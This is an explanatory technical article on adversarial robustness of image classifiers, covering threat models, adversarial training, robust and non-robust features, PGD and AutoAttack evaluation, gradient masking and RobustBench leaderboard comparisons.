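# Feature-level robustness measures and measured resistance to adversarial attack

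## Robust features, proxies and adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a neural network labels a photograph "panda", but labels it as something else after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. They also found that a perturbation made for one network could fool another trained on different images.

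Broadly, there are two ways to build a network that resists adversarial attack. The direct way is to attack the network during training so that it learns from its failures. The indirect way is to train or select networks, without attacking them, for a proxy, which is a property that seems to go with resistance, such as small gradients or hidden features that barely overlap. Whether proxies produce resistance to a competent attacker is an empirical question.

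### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, the claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a bus.

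These attacks try to make a trained network give a wrong answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls them evasion attacks in its taxonomy. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test the worst case.

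A perturbation budget, written ε, usually defines the attacker's capabilities. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

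Researchers use these norms for convenience. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain, and that other researchers have also studied rotations and smooth distortions. A small norm also doesn't guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on images produced by attacking their best network, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label.

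### Robust error and adversarial training

With a threat model in hand, robust error has a compact definition. It is the average, over inputs, of the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, x an input and y the correct label. The attacker picks the perturbation δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, and the expectation averages the resulting loss over inputs. *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, uses a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so R is the share of inputs that the network mislabels under at least one allowed perturbation.

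Researchers usually cannot compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so they run an attack and use the worst perturbation it finds. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, because a stronger attack may find failures that a weaker one missed.

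Adversarial training reduces R directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as two nested problems, an attacker's maximisation inside a trainer's minimisation:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta)$$

At every training step, the trainer uses the current network to generate a new attack on each image in a batch, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that increase the loss and moves it back within the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside.

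Adversarial training partly protects networks from attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% of attacked ones. The network from Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% on attacked ones. The best adversarially trained network listed in April 2026, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

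### Useful features and robust features

Why would an accurate network be so easy to fool in the first place? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that it relies on evidence that is genuine but fragile. They treat a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. (Elsewhere "feature" often means a direction in a hidden layer; here it means a function of the input.) The label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if on average it points towards the correct label:

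$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so after the attacker has done the worst that the set of allowed perturbations Δ(x) permits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean inputs, but the correlation may not hold under attack. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both kinds lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues supported this idea with experiments that separate the two in image datasets.

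### A linear example

A toy case adapted from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the fragility. Suppose a classifier adds up 101 features, each with weight 1, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. One strong feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the other 100 are weak, averaging 0.05 each in that direction. Ignoring noise, the score in the correct direction is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6, and five of those six points come from the weak features.

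An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does best by pushing every feature 0.1 against the correct label. This lowers the score by 101 × 0.1 = 10.1, to −4.1, so the classifier gets the answer wrong. Each weak feature falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and now favors the wrong label, while the strong feature changes little relative to its size. A classifier that used the strong feature alone would start with a score of only 1, but the same attack would lower it to 0.9, and its answer would still be correct.

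Real features are noisy, and classifiers use the weak ones because the noise averages out over many of them. In the version that Tsipras and colleagues analyse, the strong feature is right, for example, 95% of the time. The weak features have unit variance, and pooling d of them gives the right answer more than 99% of the time if each has a mean of at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.03 is enough, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the sign of every mean. They prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy against such an attacker. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in linear models entirely to the non-robust features.

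The arithmetic generalises. For a linear score with weights w, the attacker's best perturbation lowers the score in the correct direction by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(-y\,w^{\top}\delta\big)=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the norm that goes with the attacker's norm in exactly this sense. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. In the toy case that sum is 101, and 0.1 × 101 = 10.1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, which for the same weights is √101, or about 10.05. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would therefore remove only about 1 point from the score of 6. The same classifier fails against one attacker and is comfortable against the other, although the two budgets carry the same number.

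In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded that under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the damage an attack can do to an image's classification grows with the number of pixels. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, expressed the same result in terms of features. The robust usefulness of a linear feature scaled to unit variance is its correlation with the label minus ε times the dual norm of its weights.

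Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Adding 20 uninformative inputs to the strong feature, each with weight 1, leaves the average at 1 but lets the attacker remove 2.1. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust even though nothing useful in it is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point but replied that their experiments, unlike their definitions, rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results.

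For deep networks, the formula is only a local approximation, with the input gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the input) in place of w. It can become inaccurate for perturbations smaller than the attacker's limit. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and their one-step attack, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, fooled a wide range of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the assumption of near-linearity fails. An image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

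### Proxies and the reasons for wanting one

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of resistance to attack. In the linear example, where the worst drop is ε‖w‖₁, an obvious candidate is ‖w‖₁, which can be penalised during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the first layer of a network for handwritten digits. Adversarial training gave good results with ε = 0.25, but a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, was too large and left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no regularisation benefit. They attributed this to the penalty overestimating the damage an attacker can do. The penalty stays in force even when the network classifies an input with plenty of margin, whereas the adversarial loss shrinks towards zero.

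Proxies remain appealing, largely because adversarial training takes so much computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation, and their best network needed 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found the adversarially trained ones 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

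*Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023), which searches automatically for robust network designs, saves time by using noisy images instead of adversarial ones, and reports good results under attack. But noise alone is a weak substitute. In the toy case, random changes of ±0.1 mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 1, while the deliberate attack shifts it by 10.1. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise of this kind, it still got 86.2% of adversarial digits wrong, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

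Another motive is to understand why a network resists attack, since a robust accuracy of 70% shows only how often it did. A quantity that reliably tracked resistance might help identify the mechanism, and Kim and colleagues describe how researchers have built new training schemes on such measures.

Another reason to use a proxy is to avoid choosing an attack in advance. A comment on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that adversarial training needs a model of what the attacker may do, and for some uses nobody can write one down. A goal like "small gradients" only partly avoids this problem, because someone still has to choose the norm for measuring the gradient, and as the linear example shows, that amounts to choosing an attacker.

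### Three meanings of "predict"

Researchers who say that a proxy predicts robustness may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

They may mean that, across many networks, a better value of the proxy goes with higher robust accuracy. Even then, it matters exactly what the proxy correlates with. Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared a range of measures with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust error on test images minus robust error on training images. The size of the input gradient was among the more consistent measures, but larger gradients went with smaller gaps. This does not show that large gradients protect a network, because a network that fails on every attacked image, in training and test alike, also has a gap of zero.

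The claim that training a network to improve the proxy raises its robust accuracy is a causal one. A correlation between the two does not establish it, since the architecture or the training data may drive both. An unfavourable correlation does not refute it either. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites studies in which penalising the input gradient improved robustness, alongside the correlations from Kim and colleagues, and these findings can both be true. However, the success of one gradient penalty does not mean another will work. RobustBench includes a network from a 2020 paper on regularising the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input, that classifies 93.79% of clean images correctly but only 0.26% of attacked ones.

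For security, the gain must also survive an attack built for that particular network. MeanSparse is a method that sparsifies a network's hidden features after training. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to the added operation, accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Bunzel, relying on AutoAttack alone, names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, which ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, places it second, behind the unmodified network.

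## How the robustness of networks is measured and compared

Robust accuracy depends on both the network and the attack, so comparing networks fairly requires knowing how each was attacked. Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of PGD, which is also used to generate images for adversarial training.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes the image outside the allowed region, the attack projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest image inside. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

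$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

where S is the set of allowed images, P_S is the projection and η is the step size. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, so every pixel value moves by the full η.

If a pixel value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attacker can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. With a random start at 103, a step size of 2 and a gradient that keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, three steps take the value to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection then brings it back to 108. PGD updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way at once. Many evaluators also use restarts, in which they run PGD again from other random points and count the network as failing on the image if any run succeeds.

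The evaluator chooses the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss, and poor choices make a network look stronger than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps. Very small steps avoid this plateau but don't improve the final result. Using many steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD evaluation, also warns that results are sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation details.

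### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take these choices out of the evaluator's hands, by fixing the settings of all four attacks.

Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss is PGD with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and the attack checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

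Targeted Auto-PGD uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy has a weakness. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein's replacement is a ratio of score differences:

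$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{best wrong score}-\text{correct score}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}$$

If the top three scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the top one belongs to the correct class, the loss is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget, by treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the network's scores with up to 5,000 queries, and keeps the changes that help.

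An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, from Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020), show why they wanted such different attacks. The figures are accuracies in per cent, for an attack budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
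|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient-based attacks yield nearly the same accuracy on the network from Mądry and colleagues. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD almost entirely fails against the second network, but the targeted version reduces that network's accuracy to zero. On the third network, FAB causes no additional misclassifications, and Square Attack lowers accuracy the most.

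Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

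### Upper bounds and certificates

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a failed attack on an image does not rule out a successful one. A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation changes the network's classification of a given image, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

For a linear classifier the two bounds meet. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size

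$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\|w\|_*}$$

where b is a constant added to the score and ‖w‖∗ is again the dual norm. In the earlier toy case, with a score of 6 and 101 weights of 1, this gives 6/101, or about 0.059, in the ℓ∞ norm. No smaller perturbation can change the answer, and a slightly larger one will.

For deep networks, there is usually a gap between the bounds, but it can be narrow. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack reduced the network's measured accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures 0.64 points apart. Such results were harder to get on photographs. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Researchers who build certifiable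 networks often attack them as well, as *LipShiFT* (2025) does with AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) defines as a network's gradients not being useful for finding adversarial examples. Masking can make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary further from the image, as robustness would, because the gradient no longer points towards the boundary.

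The rounding problem with cross-entropy is one cause, and adversarial training with a one-step attack is another. Gomes plotted the loss of networks trained this way along the gradient direction and found that it rose sharply next to the image and then fell quickly, so a single long step lands beyond the region where the loss is high.

Gomes gives several checks, most of them from Athalye and colleagues (2018):

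- An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.
- An attack that uses gradients should do at least as much damage as one that can only query the network, because it has strictly more information.
- Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace any picture with any other.

Gomes trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its accuracy is 35.0% under a one-step attack, 39.0% under a query-only attack and, as expected, lowest under PGD, at 29.5%. A network trained with one-step attacks at a budget of 16/255 has a clean accuracy of 71.0%. The one-step attack appears to raise this to 77.0% at a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, but PGD reduces it to 0.0% at both budgets.

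Passing the checks does not rule out gradient masking. In Gomes's tests, Feature Scatter, a published defence, scored 71.5% under the one-step attack, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under the query-only attack, and an unlimited attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The only possible warning sign in these results is the small drop from the one-step attack to PGD, yet AutoAttack cut accuracy to 39.0%.

Comparing the results of the attacks in AutoAttack provides a further check, since a large disagreement between them may indicate gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing on its networks that Auto-PGD had missed, which it considers consistent with no masking. It makes sense to run these checks on each trained network rather than once per method, because even well-established methods can mask gradients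 under some training settings. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing with an accompanying automated tool, this happens with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

### Adaptive attacks

To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out which part of a defence would hinder a standard attack and then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to get around it. If a network adds random noise, for example, its gradient differs on every pass. Croce and Hein dealt with this by averaging 20 gradients at each step. If the gradients vanish because the class scores are too large, dividing the scores by a constant may fix the problem.

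*MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the sparsification method described earlier, tests its defence with an adaptive attack. The attack adds a second term to PGD's objective, with weight λ, that penalises changes to the features on which the defence acts. This pushes the attack towards perturbations that bypass the defence. With λ = 0, the attack is ordinary 50-step PGD. In tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, the adapted attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but the defended network kept a significant advantage. This is better evidence than PGD alone would give, though a different adaptive attack might be more effective.

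Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and RobustBench points out that by definition they can't be standardised. Language models may reduce this work, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can break published defences. The most effective approach was to have the model write code for a standard attack such as PGD, then repeatedly test it against the defence and improve it.

### What has to match

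A difference in robust accuracy between two networks can be attributed to a training method only if both were attacked with the same norm, perturbation budget and effort. The networks also need comparable training data, architectures and clean accuracy.

A stronger attack alone can lower a network's measured accuracy by several percentage points. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network, that scores 39.98% on ImageNet under ten-step PGD and 34.96% under AutoAttack. Suppose a new method scores 43% under ten-step PGD. Its apparent gain of three points is smaller than the five-point difference between the two attacks on the same network, so the new method may only have made PGD less effective.

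Subtracting five points from every PGD result would not fix this, because the difference varies. For two larger adversarially trained networks in the same comparison it was 3.1 and 1.8 points. (The AutoAttack figures are identical to RobustBench's, so they may come from a different sample of images. Sampling could explain a point or so of the difference, but hardly five.)

The norm and the budget must match because resistance to one threat may not carry over to another. For example, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinarily trained network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

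Training data can affect robust accuracy more than the method under study does. The RobustBench leaderboard lists two networks from a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, and the one without has 57.14%. Bunzel found that 26.5% of the networks on the leaderboard were trained with extra data. Network size also affects robust accuracy. A 2023 method from Wang and colleagues scores 70.69% with WideResNet-70-16 and 67.31% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

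Networks with nearly equal robust accuracy can differ in accuracy on clean images. *EasyRobust* (2025), a training toolkit, compares its own ResNet-50 with one from another library. Their accuracies under AutoAttack are 34.9% and 34.96%, but the toolkit's network is 1.08 points more accurate on clean images.

Often one network has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a combined classifier called MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the leading network from Bartoldson and colleagues. If an attacker perturbs a fraction q of the inputs, the expected accuracies are 95.19 − 25.48q and 93.68 − 19.97q, so MixedNUTS is more accurate when q is below about 27%. This example supports Bunzel's argument against merging the two accuracies into a single score, because the right weighting depends on how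 often attacks happen.

### Sampling error and training runs

Robust accuracy is an estimate from a finite number of test images. If the true value is p and there are n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.6 percentage points when it is measured on 1,000 images, and 0.5 points on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Samples of around a thousand are common because strong attacks are slow. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

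Robust accuracy measured on a very small sample can be far from the figure for the whole test set. In RobustBench's tutorial, a network has a robust accuracy of 52.0% on 50 images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The official figure, from all four attacks and the whole test set, is 59.53%. More attacks can only lower accuracy on a given set of images, so the higher figure must be due to the different images. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

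Testing both networks on the same images makes a comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose two networks disagree on 100 of 1,000 attacked images, with one right on 55 of these and the other on 45. The gap is one percentage point, with a standard error of about one point, so the result is poor evidence that either network is better.

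Shortcuts in testing also shift the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and three attacks to save computation. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's, but this does not harm the comparison as long as every network is tested the same way.

Training is also random, so robustness can vary between runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for its fast training method, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. Without the paper's safeguard, about half of the runs collapsed into catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its resistance to iterative ones. A researcher who trained the unprotected version only once could therefore have reported an excellent result without seeing the collapse.

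### Comparing over a range of budgets

A single budget can give a misleading ranking even if everything else matches. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers, at three ℓ∞ budgets. The robust accuracies, converted from error rates, were as follows.

| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin penalty with adversarial training | Margin penalty for two norms |
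|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only one of them could rank adversarial training first, third or last. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported a single budget.

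They also prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second.

Robust error can be plotted against the perturbation budget ε. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x. Robust error at budget ε is the share of images with r(x) no greater than ε, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. Some researchers instead report the average of r(x), which discards most of the information in the curve. Suppose one network has r(x) = 4/255 for every image, while another has r(x) = 0 for half the images and 8/255 for the rest. Both average 4/255, but at a budget of 2/255 the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 6/255, the first has 0% and the second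 still has 50%.

A curve can also show that a network was trained too narrowly for one budget. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the curve bent near the budget they had used in training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

The sensible range of budgets depends on the data. In a set of traffic-sign images, Risse and colleagues found two images from different classes only 0.07 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1. For handwritten digits, the smallest such distance was 0.88. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for digits, but it would let an attacker turn some traffic signs into others, and no classifier could be right about both.

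The reliability of these curves depends on the strength of the attack used to measure them. Risse and colleagues used PGD for the ℓ∞ curves, so a network with masked gradients would appear more robust than it is at every budget. Their networks were also weak by current standards. The larger network from Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 8% for Risse and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The table shows that rankings can reverse, but it is weak evidence about which of the four methods is best for a modern network.

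Evaluators can check such results with transferred attacks, making adversarial images on one network and testing them on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that these images fool the second network surprisingly often. Gradient masking cannot hinder the attack, because it never uses the second network's gradients. If a network scores 70% under PGD but 50% on transferred images, its true robust accuracy is at most 50%, and masked gradients may have weakened the PGD attack. A high score on transferred images is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the perturbations were made to fool a different network.

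### The leaderboard and its critics

RobustBench addresses these problems by fixing the norm, budget and attack, and by restricting which defences may enter. Croce and colleagues accept networks only if their gradients are generally non-zero, their output involves no randomness, and they do not run an optimisation procedure for each input. Defences that break these rules often obstruct gradient-based attacks without being much more robust. Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows both a network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

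The distinction can decide which network ranks first, as the earlier CIFAR-10 example showed. The table lists the leaders on RobustBench's four main tests, including networks from Wang and colleagues (2023) and Xu and colleagues (2023). The last two columns give the best MeanSparse network's robust accuracy, as Bunzel reports it under AutoAttack and as RobustBench lists it. Accuracies are in per cent.

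| Test | Leader on RobustBench | Clean | Robust | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 95.54 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Xu and colleagues | 78.62 | 59.68 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

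MeanSparse would lead all four tests if networks were ranked by AutoAttack alone, but its RobustBench figures are 2.2 to 3.2 points lower, and it leads none. Some of the other gaps between networks are too small to mean much. On ImageNet, for example, the top two networks are 0.12 points apart, which is six of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses.

The rankings have also barely changed. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024 and that the leaderboard's datasets had been the same for years. There may therefore be better networks that nobody has submitted.

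Other recent criticism concerns AutoAttack's use as a general standard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, uses weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so its results could not distinguish them. Weaker attacks are a reasonable choice for ranking such networks, but they are not better evidence of security. The paper also cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters if the system has a detector, which the usual threat model leaves out.

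*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues more broadly that inconsistent testing can severely distort results and create a false sense of security. It proposes AttackBench, a framework that compares implementations of gradient-based attacks to find which ones come closest to a network's true worst case. *Auto-ART* describes the question of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". One of its examples is diffusion-based purification, which uses a random generative process to clean each image before classification. Evaluators had overestimated its robustness by running the random process only once and computing its gradients incorrectly.

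## Training on data that contains only robust features

If ordinary training picks up non-robust features because they help predict the label, a network trained on images without them should learn only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by modifying the CIFAR-10 training images. They did not train the final network on adversarial examples, so the content of its training data is the proxy for its resistance to attack.

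### Building the robustified dataset

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues could not simply delete the fragile ones. They began with an adversarially trained network, on the assumption that the features it uses are mostly robust. In this experiment, the features are the values in the network's last hidden layer, which feed a linear classifier. For each training image x with label y, they took another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until its hidden features nearly matched those of x:

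$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here g(x) is the vector of hidden features for x, and x_r is the altered image. The search took 1,000 steps and could change the image by any amount within the range of valid pixel values. The new dataset pairs the final image with the label y.

Suppose x shows a frog and the random starting image shows a truck. The finished image is labeled "frog" and has roughly the frog's values for every feature that the adversarially trained network uses. Features that the network doesn't use, including the fragile ones that indicate "truck", keep their values from the starting image. Images for other frogs start from cats, ships and so on, so over the whole dataset these values carry no information about the label. This relies on the search not changing the unused features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

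They then trained a new network on the rewritten images in the ordinary way and attacked it on the original test images. As a control, they used the same method to build a second dataset from an ordinarily trained network. The table gives accuracies in per cent under PGD with two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
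| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, robustified images built from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget. The control network has almost no robust accuracy, so the gain comes from the adversarially trained network's features rather than from rewriting the images. At the larger budget, however, the network trained on robustified images has less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is also lower.

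Ilyas and colleagues explained part of this gap by testing the network under attack at ε = 0.25. Its accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% on robustified versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the original test images. So some of its robustness doesn't carry over to new images, and more is lost because original images differ from robustified ones.

They also checked the attack by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and by trying a loss based on differences between class scores, which avoids the rounding problem of cross-entropy. Both left accuracy at 48.27%. The budgets are small, though. Moving every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the larger budget in the table.

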